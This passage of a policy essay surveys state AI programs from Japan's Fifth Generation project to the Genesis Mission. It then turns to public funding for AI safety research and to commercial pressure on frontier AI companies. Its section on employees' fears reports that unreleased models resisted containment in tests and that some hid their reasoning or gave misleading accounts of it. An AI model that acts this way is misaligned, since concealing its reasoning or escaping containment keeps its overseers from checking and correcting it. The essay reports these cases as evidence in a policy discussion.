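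In March 1988 Lockheed's version handled a stuck fuel valve, replanned a mission and advised a simulated pilot on evading an attack. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight, so it had to become six times faster to run in real time. At the rate of progress ICOT measured, that would have taken about four years. DARPA had expected something similar and was not worried.

The computers improved as planned, and a second demonstration of the Pilot's Associate in November 1989 also succeeded. The Air Force hoped to have a system flying within three years, but by about 1991 it was clear that the project would never get that far. The Good Science Project credits Lockheed's engineers with useful lessons about making several expert systems work together. One weakness was that the project's managers depended on speech recognition and faster computers from other DARPA programs, but had no authority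 over the people running those programs.

#### Autonomous Land Vehicle

The Autonomous Land Vehicle was an eight-wheeled robot that Martin Marietta built and tested near Denver. In 1985 it followed a paved road for about a kilometer at walking speed, and within a few years it reached about 20 kilometers an hour. Shadows and changes in the light caused errors in its vision system. The project was mainly meant to advance computer vision, and no military service had promised to buy the result.

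Frequent public demonstrations encouraged the engineers to make the vehicle work on one particular road, sometimes at the expense of more general vision research. Roland and Shiman titled their section on this problem "The Tyranny of the Demonstration." DARPA ended the project in the late 1980s.

Meanwhile, Carnegie Mellon received money from the same program for its own vehicle, Navlab, and had more freedom to experiment. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at the university, trained a small neural network to steer Navlab from examples of human driving. In 1995 a later Navlab steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while its passengers worked the accelerator and brakes. The university's teams in DARPA's driverless races came out of this work.

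#### Battle Management

Battle Management had the least dramatic goal and the best claim to have met it. Its main customer was the Navy's Pacific Fleet, whose staff in Hawaii had to work out what to do when a ship broke down or plans changed. The developers set up prototypes at the fleet's headquarters, where officers could try the software on real problems and report its faults. One program tracked which ships were ready and suggested replacements. Others simulated campaigns and estimated what forces a plan would need. The Army had a similar project for land warfare, which achieved less.

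DARPA's most celebrated success in this area was DART, the Gulf War logistics program. Engineers built it in a few months, working alongside the military planners who would use it.

#### The technology underneath

DARPA spent only part of the money on the showcase systems. It also supported MOSIS, a service that put many researchers' chip designs on the same silicon wafer, so that a university could test a chip without paying for a whole production run. It backed the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with up to 65,536 simple processors. Its maker went bankrupt in 1994, but researchers learned a good deal about programming parallel computers.

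Speech recognition did well under Strategic Computing. By 1987 Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognized 1,000 words with over 90 percent accuracy, as quickly as people spoke. This was far short of the plan's goal of 10,000 words in an office, but several groups were competing on shared tests, and progress continued after the program ended.

The original aim of general machine intelligence faded, and DARPA never got the all-purpose expert system it had hoped for. Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, cut AI funding sharply because he thought DARPA should fund whatever was advancing fastest, which at the time was parallel computing. By the early 1990s, a broader federal program for high-performance computing had absorbed much of what remained.

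### Did these programs fail, or come too early?

Defenders of both programs can point out that computers now talk, drive and advise pilots. The programs may have had sound goals but come too early, when hardware was too slow. One test is whether the same methods worked once computers became fast enough.

In 1993, researchers on the Fifth Generation project forecast that by 2000 a large cabinet of processors could make a billion inferences a second. An ordinary server can now do that, yet logic programming remains a specialty, useful for some kinds of planning, checking and database work. ICOT, the project's research institute, was right that AI would run on parallel machines. But today's machines do so by multiplying large tables of numbers, and ICOT had set out to replace computers designed for numerical work.

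Strategic Computing's record is more mixed. The Autonomous Land Vehicle combined cameras and laser scanners, as driverless cars still do, so its hardware was ahead of its time. Its software was mostly a dead end because engineers wrote the rules for finding a road by hand, while later systems learned to do it from examples. Expert systems never developed into general intelligence, however fast they ran.

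A program with a deadline also fails, in a sense, if it comes too early. A company or agency that waited until 2005 could have bought much better processors for a tiny fraction of the price. The money did the most lasting good where waiting would not have helped, as in training people and collecting data from real roads and speech.

### China's state programs

In 1986 the Chinese government began the 863 Program, a high-technology plan that included research on intelligent computers. The researchers at first meant to follow the example of Japan's Fifth Generation project, but Li Guojie, who became head of the national center for this work in 1990, decided against building special machines for AI. His team instead built a general-purpose parallel computer from commercial processors and had it running Unix in 1993.

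This computer, the Dawning 1, led to a company now called Sugon. In 2010 one of Sugon's machines ranked second on the international list of fastest supercomputers. Because the researchers were able to abandon the original approach within a few years, the program gave China an industry, though not an intelligent computer.

China's newer programs are much harder to judge. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, announced that China would match the leaders in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese AI has advanced enormously since then, but the plan had no single budget, and local governments, universities and private companies all spent money for their own reasons. A hedge fund financed DeepSeek, whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. The government helped pay for the education of many of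 DeepSeek's engineers, but it could have done that without a plan for AI.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and the national science ministry support, is a narrower case. In 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but hardly anyone used it. Tang Jie, who led the work, had helped found Zhipu, which became one of China's leading AI developers. As in Japan, the people the project brought together mattered more than the technology it was meant to produce.

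### What the better projects had in common

| Project | Approach | Early user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | Logic programming throughout | None outside the project | Working machines, no products |
| Pilot's Associate | Two teams, both using expert systems | Air Force | Good demonstrations, never fielded |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Several research groups | None committed | Slow vehicle, but a basis for later ones |
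| Battle Management | Mainly expert systems | Pacific Fleet staff | Software that officers could use |
| Speech recognition | Several competing groups | None at first | Steady progress and later products |
| Dawning | Special AI machines dropped early | Buyers of ordinary computers | A supercomputer industry |

Having a user early on seems to have helped. Shapiro thought ICOT's applications had suffered because researchers developed them in an artificial setting, and that the people who needed them should have developed them instead. But having a user isn't enough, since the Air Force was enthusiastic about the Pilot's Associate and still never flew it in combat.

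Trying several approaches also helps, as long as each can get far enough to prove itself. Suppose there are four ways to build something, each with an independent 20 percent chance of working. A government that picks one has a 20 percent chance of success. If it can afford to try all four, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59 percent

However, a quarter of the money may not be enough for any of them. This is a reason to split the money in the early years, when experiments are cheap, and concentrate it later. Japan did the opposite, choosing logic programming before most of the research had begun. Nobody had an opportunity to replace logic programming itself, but the planners did leave room for changes within it. According to ICOT, they planned each stage in detail only at the end of the one before, which allowed the researchers to replace Prolog when it didn't suit parallel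 machines.

A program is harder to hold to account when its goals can change. When Fuchi said in 1989 that the project was about parallel processing, skeptics could reasonably suspect that he was redefining success to fit the results. Li's change of direction was more convincing because it came before the results, and because customers then judged the computers.

Six projects are too few to establish a general rule, but a broader study gives some support to the idea that such programs should stay close to research. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Sakakibara compared companies' patents before, during and after they joined many Japanese government-sponsored research groups. The groups seemed most effective when they worked on basic research. They also did better when members had more to learn from one another, and somewhat worse when members competed for the same customers.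 ICOT's members were direct competitors, so they had little reason to help one another turn its research into products.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, has set more specific goals. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists quantum computers that are not prone to error by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within ten years.

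#### The money and the partners

In July 2026 Kratsios announced that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion (Dahlkamp, 2026, *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*). At least some of this is existing agencies changing how they spend their money. Kratsios told a House committee that the $5 billion would come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Scientific American, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

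The Department of Energy's first $320 million for the Genesis Mission, in December 2025, went largely to its own national laboratories, according to Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. The department then held an open competition for $293 million, which drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July 2026 it chose 278 projects, fewer than 6 percent of the submissions. It added more in October, including 12 Phase II projects, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, put the new Phase II awards at $159 million, or about $13 million each on average.

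Companies join a consortium and contribute their own AI tools and computing, which the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) values at $2.5 billion. This costs taxpayers less than building everything from scratch, and it avoids ICOT's mistake of competing with the mainstream computer industry. But a company that lends its tools for free may expect to sell them later, and laboratories that build their research around one company's model could find it costly to switch.

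#### Results so far

By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, had expanded its list of scientific challenges from 26 to 33, and had brought a new supercomputer, Lux, online in less than a year. These are mostly measures of activity, but it is too soon to expect much else from projects that started in the summer.

Genesis has some features that helped earlier programs. It supports many approaches to many problems, and scientists at the national laboratories can be its first users. Some projects also have goals that outsiders could check. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads one that is supposed to simulate up to a billion situations on the electric grid in 24 hours. Grid operators could check whether the simulations are accurate enough to help them decide where to build a power line.

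The overall goal of doubling productivity in ten years, which requires growth of about 7 percent a year, is much harder to check because the result depends on what officials count. If they divide the number of papers by the money spent, a 20 percent budget cut with no change in output would look like a 25 percent gain in productivity. AI can also increase the number of papers without producing more important ones, as Qian and colleagues found for NIH grants written with heavy use of language models. If the benefits take as long to appear as Fieldhouse and Mertens found for earlier nondefense research, many will arrive around or after the deadline.

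The department could reduce this problem by choosing its measures now and comparing funded projects with similar applicants that narrowly missed funding. It received more than 5,000 submissions, so it should have plenty of applicants to compare.

Genesis also has to survive changes of government. Gil told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that the mission needs Congress to spend more on research and to pass a bipartisan law making it permanent. Such a law would protect long projects from cancellation by a new president. It could also make the mission's mistakes harder to correct, unless Congress requires the department to review its approaches along the way and end the ones that aren't working.

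## Public money for AI safety research

The Genesis Mission pays for AI that might speed up science. Governments spend far less on AI safety research. Much of that research concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Some of the people most worried about AI want governments to fund much more of this work, while others who share that worry think government money would make it worse.

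### Work that companies leave undone

Companies fix failures that drive customers away. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the examples of chatbots that serve customers badly and driverless cars that crash. Companies have less reason to find out why larger models develop abilities that nobody predicted, because the research is expensive and earns little in the short run. Protecting AI systems from a hostile government may take years of work that no company wants to begin alone. And if AI agents from several companies cause damage together, it may be unclear who is liable, so none of them has much reason to prevent it.

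These are cases of the spillover problem, the usual reason for public funding. Public money can also pay people who don't depend on the companies. An employee who finds a serious flaw in their company's model may need permission to publish it, but a professor with a public grant usually doesn't. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the American government's AI safety institute, thought the companies themselves benefited from outside testing because they could credibly say "we are not grading our own homework" (*The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, 2025).

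Companies pay for a good deal of safety research, especially when it improves their products. Alignment researchers did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model, and it helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. Public grants for more work of this kind would often fund what companies would have done anyway. The case for public money is stronger for problems that customers haven't noticed yet.

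Kraprayoon suggested that agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their AI research money to security and reliability. Based on the $2.8 billion the president requested for fiscal year 2026, that would be $140 million to $280 million a year.

### Habryka and Wentworth on government money

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community, argued that NSF funding would probably do the field more harm than good. Habryka had talked to several people over the years at safety organizations that took money from the NSF or other government sources, and believed that all of them regretted it. Habryka said the money strongly distorted the quality and direction of their research.

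Habryka called this a very rough outline and didn't say how many people were involved. If they had been a random sample, even a few would be informative. When five randomly chosen grantees all regret their grants, we can be 95 percent confident that more than half of all grantees do, because

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

But they were people Habryka happened to know, and people with a bad experience are more likely to talk about it. The story is therefore weak evidence about grantees' experiences in general, though it is a good reason to survey them properly.

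Habryka also thought that the field already had plenty of money, that NSF involvement would attract people hostile to the field's aims, and that prestigious research on the dangers of very capable AI could encourage a race to build it. The last concern is weaker now that companies and governments are openly racing.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, went further, arguing that a field made up only of hobbyists would do better than one with government funding. He preferred the existing mix of funding, which was mostly private, to either. His argument begins with a folk tale. A farmer catches a leprechaun, who shows him the tree where some gold is buried. The farmer ties a ribbon around the tree, makes the leprechaun promise not to remove it, and goes home for a shovel. When he comes back, every tree in the forest has a ribbon.

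Wentworth argues that weak research can do harm even if good research continues, because good researchers then have trouble finding one another, newcomers learn from the wrong people, and officials who ask an expert for advice usually choose a bad one.

Suppose a field has 10 good projects and 40 weak ones, and a typical reader approves of 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the weak ones. The reader approves of 8 of each, so half of the projects they approve of are good. Then a government program adds 10 good projects and 190 weak ones. The field now has twice as many good projects, but the reader approves of 16 good projects and 46 weak ones, so only about a quarter of the projects they approve of are good.

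If readers approved of only 5 percent of the weak projects, they would accept 16 good projects and about 12 weak ones. They would be better off than before the program, with twice as many good projects and a higher share of good ones. Wentworth's argument therefore depends on how many weak projects a government would fund and how easily people can recognize them.

### What happened to nanotechnology

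Habryka's main historical example is nanotechnology, which the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall discusses in *Where Is My Flying Car?* In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea of tiny machines that would build things atom by atom. The American government started its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and has since spent more than $40 billion on it. In Hall's account, the money went to chemists and materials scientists who relabeled their existing work. They then had good reason to disown Drexler's machines, which sounded like science fiction and competed for the same budget. People who share Hall's view joke that a Federal AI Initiative with billions of dollars to spend would be the best way to slow AI down.

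The usual reply is that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology didn't flourish outside the United States either. An American program could explain why Americans stopped working on it, but Japanese and European researchers could have carried on, and other fields with large public budgets there did well. This reply isn't conclusive, because many governments modeled their programs on the American one and may have copied its mistakes. A simpler explanation is that the machines are extremely hard to build. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that they were impossible.

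One of Drexler's proposals did succeed. In 1981 he suggested designing new proteins as a first step toward molecular machines. David Baker of the University of Washington, a public university, later designed new proteins with help from federal grants and shared a Nobel Prize for the work. So government money didn't stop all progress toward Drexler's goal, though most of that work went on under another name.

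Hall's claim about relabeling is more convincing than the claim that it killed the field. Scientists describe their work to suit whatever the government is funding, and an AI safety program would tempt them to do the same.

### French mathematics and the problem of checking

One of Wentworth's critics pointed to France, which pays for many permanent research posts in mathematics. By the critic's count, French mathematicians had won 13 Fields Medals, the best-known prize in mathematics, and Americans 15, which gave France about four times as many per person. The critic thought that a field's success depends mostly on the nature of its problems, who joins at the start and how many secure jobs it offers, and saw little evidence that private money attracts better people.

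Another reader objected that mathematics is a special case because anyone with the right training can check a proof. A safety paper can contain correct mathematics and still have nothing to do with how AI systems behave.

Some safety research can come close to mathematical standards. If f is a program, X is the set of inputs it might receive and P is a property it should have, a proof can establish that

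P(f(x)) holds for every x in X

and a computer can check the proof line by line. For a firewall, P might be that no message gets through unless it comes from an approved sender. But a computer can't check that P captures everything people mean by "safe," or that X includes everything the system will meet in the world. Nobody knows how to write down P for a model that gives advice to a head of government.

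Researchers usually test such a model instead. If it passes all of n independent tests, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about 3 million tests, and even that assumes the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

Checking a system is also easier when its designers planned for it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Similarly, it may be easier to build a new system with safety guarantees than to prove that an existing one is safe.

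Safety research is therefore harder to check than mathematics but easier than the fields where weak work accumulates unnoticed. Funders face a risk because reviewers can agree most easily about the parts they can check, which may not be the parts that matter most.

### If governments will pay anyway

Some safety researchers accept much of this criticism and still want their colleagues to apply for public money. They expect governments to spend more on AI safety as voters become concerned, but to have little idea what to fund. If the first applications come from groups that are good at winning grants but know little about the subject, those applications will shape officials' idea of a safety project, and serious proposals will then seem strange to them.

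One study of American astronomers and psychologists found that writing a federal grant proposal took the lead scientist 116 hours and the other investigators 55 hours, or more than four working weeks in total. A private funder of safety research may ask for a proposal of only two pages.

This argument shows only that good researchers shouldn't leave public funding to others once it exists, not that the funding is a good idea. It also assumes that they can take the money without being distorted by it, which Habryka denies.

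### Four government programs

Britain and the United States have chosen AI safety projects using several of the methods that governments use for other research. Their programs provide some evidence about which fears are justified.

#### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call for proposals (2023) offered $20 million over two years for about 18 projects, with a limit of $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, contributed $5 million. The NSF used peer review and let its charitable partners watch, but it made the decisions itself.

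Applicants had to specify what kind of safety they would provide, under what assumptions, and how they would test it. These rules should have kept out vague proposals. They also favored systems for which people can define safety, such as a robot that must not hit anything.

NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round. Judging by the agency's descriptions, only two were mainly about generative models like ChatGPT. Most of the rest dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or ways to make reinforcement learning safe. Two of the 11 grants went to members of one robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, as Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of the investigators had backgrounds in control theory, in formal methods (mathematical techniques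 for proving that software is correct) or in systems that combine software and machinery.

The NSF had asked for this kind of work and its philanthropic partners had agreed to the program, although a skeptic could say that engineers were relabeling their existing methods, as they had with nanotechnology. Some of the work is plainly useful. For example, a University of Virginia team looks for rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails. But the program focused much less on frontier AI than some people may have hoped.

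The last deadline was in January 2024, and the NSF has since archived the call. The agency has been planning a different program with DARPA, called AI Forge. Granted AI, a grant-search company, expects it to offer universities $750,000 to $3 million for projects lasting up to a year.

#### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then judged the full proposals. Sixty applicants, fewer than 8 percent of the total, won grants.

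The institute chose a broader group than the NSF had. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives would keep AI systems under control, including whether developers should make a system forget some of what it learns. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group at Stanford is trying to make the results of training easier to predict.

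The project's first papers have begun to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), funded jointly with Coefficient Giving, is about a technique for shaping a model's values before the last stage of its training. OpenAI has published its own research on how far that technique generalizes. Because the subject is close to what the companies work on, the public money probably adds more by paying outsiders to test a method that companies might otherwise judge for themselves than by opening a new line of research.

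The outsiders are not completely independent, however. OpenAI put up £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contributed. Researchers who get company money through a government institute are probably freer than those who get it directly, but they might still hesitate to embarrass a sponsor if they expect to apply again.

The UK AI Security Institute had promised a second round in the summer of 2026. It later told applicants on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar program was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The institute has also given 20 smaller grants of up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and institutions from AI-related risks (*Strengthening AI Resilience*).

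#### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which follows the ARPA model, gave one program director, David Dalrymple (known as davidad), £59 million for a program called Safeguarded AI. He set out to develop AI systems with mathematical guarantees about what they will do.

An important part of the plan was a competition for a single team to develop the machine learning, with a budget of £18 million according to DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025). Dalrymple stopped it in November 2025, close to the application deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and companies would probably soon provide many of the abilities the team was meant to develop. He thought he would most likely have picked no winner. When he told a colleague this, the colleague asked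 why they shouldn't stop at once, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

Few panels could have changed course so quickly. The change may have saved taxpayers £18 million, which Dalrymple thought would have paid for something that was going to happen anyway, but it hurt teams that had been preparing applications.

ARIA then canceled another planned competition, for uses in areas such as energy and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had started the program on the assumption that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and it concluded that that assumption was wrong. Under a new director, Nora Ammann, the program is now building free tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software along with proofs that it works. The tools' main use will be in cybersecurity, and ARIA has invited some teams to build secure components and others to attack them.

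The program has moved some distance from its original purpose. Dalrymple publicly explained the change, citing evidence about AI progress that outsiders could check. A skeptic might still see a safety project drifting toward work that any government would be glad to buy, but secure software would also limit the damage that a misaligned AI system could do.

#### The American institute

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute after the first international AI summit, in November 2023. It mainly does its own research and tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Reich, who worked there until January 2025, recalled that Congress had never authorized or funded it, so it ran on leftover money from the Commerce Department. Stanford paid Reich's salary. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later the Center for Advancing Innovation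 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's budget is small, though sources give different figures. Congress set aside $10 million for it in fiscal year 2026, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, gave the figure as $11 million and reported that the president wanted $28 million for 2027, while IFP gave its operating budget as $15 million. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

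CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of the center's parent agency took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

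The center has also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Critics fear that the White House could soften or hide findings the industry dislikes, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Nobody has shown that officials suppressed a particular result. Even so, test results that nobody outside the government can read do little to help other researchers or reassure the public.

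All four programs suffered more from abrupt changes than from the paperwork that people usually complain about. France gives its mathematicians permanent jobs, while Britain and the United States canceled competitions, replaced directors and offered a few rounds of grants. The French example is a reason to fund AI safety research steadily, but it offers little support for what the two governments have done.

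### How much money this is

| Program | Budget | Who chooses the work | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million over two years | Peer reviewers and NSF staff | Closed to applicants |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, partly private | Institute staff, outside experts and a board | First grants under way, no second round |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | One program director | Active, focused on cybersecurity |
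| CAISSI | $10 million to $15 million a year | Its own staff | No permanent director, not publishing |

The three grant programs total about $130 million at $1.30 to the pound, spread over several years and including private contributions. American businesses reported spending 500 times as much on AI research in 2023 alone. Britain's institute also has its own budget, which ABC News puts at roughly $80 million a year, about eight times its American counterpart's.

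A fairer comparison would be with what companies spend on safety, but they don't usually report it separately and would disagree about what to include. If 1 percent of American business spending on AI research in 2023 counted as safety research, it would come to $650 million, about five times the total for the three programs. A difference of a few percentage points in that share would change the comparison a great deal.

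Philanthropy matters more in AI safety than in most of science. Open Philanthropy's $5 million paid for a quarter of the NSF program. The Alignment Project turned away 41 applicants it had shortlisted, which is hard to reconcile with Habryka's claim that the field already had enough money. But some of those applicants may have deserved rejection, and others may have found money elsewhere.

Researchers may be scarcer than money. If so, part of any new grant money would go to higher salaries, as Goolsbee found in other fields. Kraprayoon proposed a fellowship costing about $40 million a year to support doctoral students and recent graduates in AI security and reliability. Some fellows would spend a fixed term handing out small, fast grants, which would also train them to be program managers.

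### How to detect distortion

A funder could test Habryka's claim by asking every shortlisted applicant, before announcing its decisions, what they would work on if they had money with no conditions. Two years later, it could compare their answers with what they did. If the winners had moved further away from their plans than the rejected applicants had, the grant probably distorted their work. The rejected applicants might well have moved further, since some would have taken jobs at AI companies. Private funding also changes what people work on, as it did at the American universities that lost federal money.

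Outside experts could also judge how useful each project's results were without knowing who had paid for it. Comparing the Alignment Project's 60 winners with its 41 unsuccessful shortlisted applicants would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. A smaller difference would probably be missed. The comparison would also have to adjust for the reviewers' scores, because the reviewers chose the winners for their promise. A funder could avoid that problem by drawing lots among the applicants near the cutoff.

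To test Wentworth's argument, someone would have to study readers instead of grantees. A funder could give new researchers a week to pick the ten most useful papers on a topic, then ask experienced researchers to rate their choices. If newcomers' choices got worse as public funding grew, while the best papers stayed as good, that would be evidence that weak research was making good work harder to find.

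The main concern with a government testing institute is which results it releases. If it announced each evaluation at the start and committed to publishing the findings after a fixed delay, outsiders could count the reports it never published. It could still leave out details that would help someone build a weapon.

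## How investors and government customers affect safety at AI companies

Public grants fund some AI safety research, but the companies that build frontier systems decide how long to test a model and whether to release it. Those companies depend on money from investors and customers, who can affect safety decisions without mentioning safety, through their expectations about what the company will deliver and when.

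Suppose a company's safety team asks for three more months to test a new model. Waiting would cost the company D in lost sales and would lower the chance of a serious accident by q. If the accident would do harm worth H, and the company would bear a share b of that harm, the company gains from waiting only if

qbH > D

Suppose delaying a model's release would cost a company $5 billion and lower the chance of $1 trillion in harm by one percentage point. The delay would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, twice what it costs the company. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than that, so it would bear at most a fifth of the harm, and waiting is worth at most $2 billion to it. A company that cared only about money would release the model without waiting.

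A large bill due soon or an impatient customer raises D, and a customer who refuses to buy an untested model lowers it.

### What Anthropic earns and owes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 and updated them on November 2, in preparation for going public later that month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second. The company had an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, mainly because it had bought expensive computing at short notice. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge.

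Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company is counting on much higher sales. About $70 billion of it is due within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

Anthropic could still afford to hold back a model for a few months. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, twice what it owed on those commitments over the next year. The greater danger is losing customers to competitors. Price cuts and discounts had already reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

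In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's statements to investors that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. This fits the formula because if every company waits, none loses customers to a rival, and D is much smaller.

The share of harm that a company would bear is probably small too. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose such risks, which gives outsiders information they might not get from a private company. But long lists of warnings also protect a company from lawsuits, so they are a poor guide to what its executives believe. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

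### Legal protections

Most companies' directors answer to shareholders, who can replace them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two further protections. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, however few shares they own.

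Outside investors therefore can't vote to speed up a release. But by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and both groups own shares that lose value if the company falls behind. Investors who can't outvote the founders can still sell their shares or decline to buy more, and the company has to pay for computing no matter who controls the board.

In an October 2025 reorganization, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic already was, with directors appointed by OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Under OpenAI's agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. Investors may see it differently, since Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*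 (2026) described Anthropic's legal status as more significant than OpenAI's foundation and said it might lead some investors to pay less for Anthropic's shares.

In November 2023, under an earlier version of OpenAI's structure, the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing him of not being candid. Nearly all of the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. The episode shows that directors with full legal authority may be unable to use it when the staff and the main investor oppose them. It doesn't show that investors overruled a safety decision, because the directors' complaint was about honesty rather than a particular model.

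### What employees fear

Anthropic and OpenAI both have stronger models that they haven't released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. In tests, the models have been hard to contain, and some have hidden their reasoning or given a misleading account of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

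The employees' accounts are good evidence that people inside the companies feel commercial pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure has changed a decision, because the employees were describing what they feared executives would do. Alarmed employees may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. The one change of plan that Mills cited was toward more caution. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security work, and that it might slow down again even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

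Anthropic had made a clearer sacrifice in April 2026, when it offered its Mythos model only to selected organizations because of the model's cyberattack capabilities. The company gave up sales, at least temporarily, although the decision also advertised how capable the model was.

To show that investors had changed a safety decision, someone would need to know what the safety staff recommended before a release, what the executives did, and why. Outside evaluators working inside the company could record this. Mowshowitz says Anthropic is willing to have such evaluators.

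Some employees and researchers have discussed keeping the most capable models for internal use only. This would remove the pressure to release them, but companies would still be under pressure to use them. A company that delays a release to satisfy its safety staff could still run the same model internally every day. Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code and does some of its safety research, and the company warned investors that a misaligned model could undermine that work. It also said that its measurements of models' alignment may become less reliable as models get better at concealing their aims.

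### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Government customers may want a company to remove its safety restrictions, even though they have no shareholders. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic do so in early 2026. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail.

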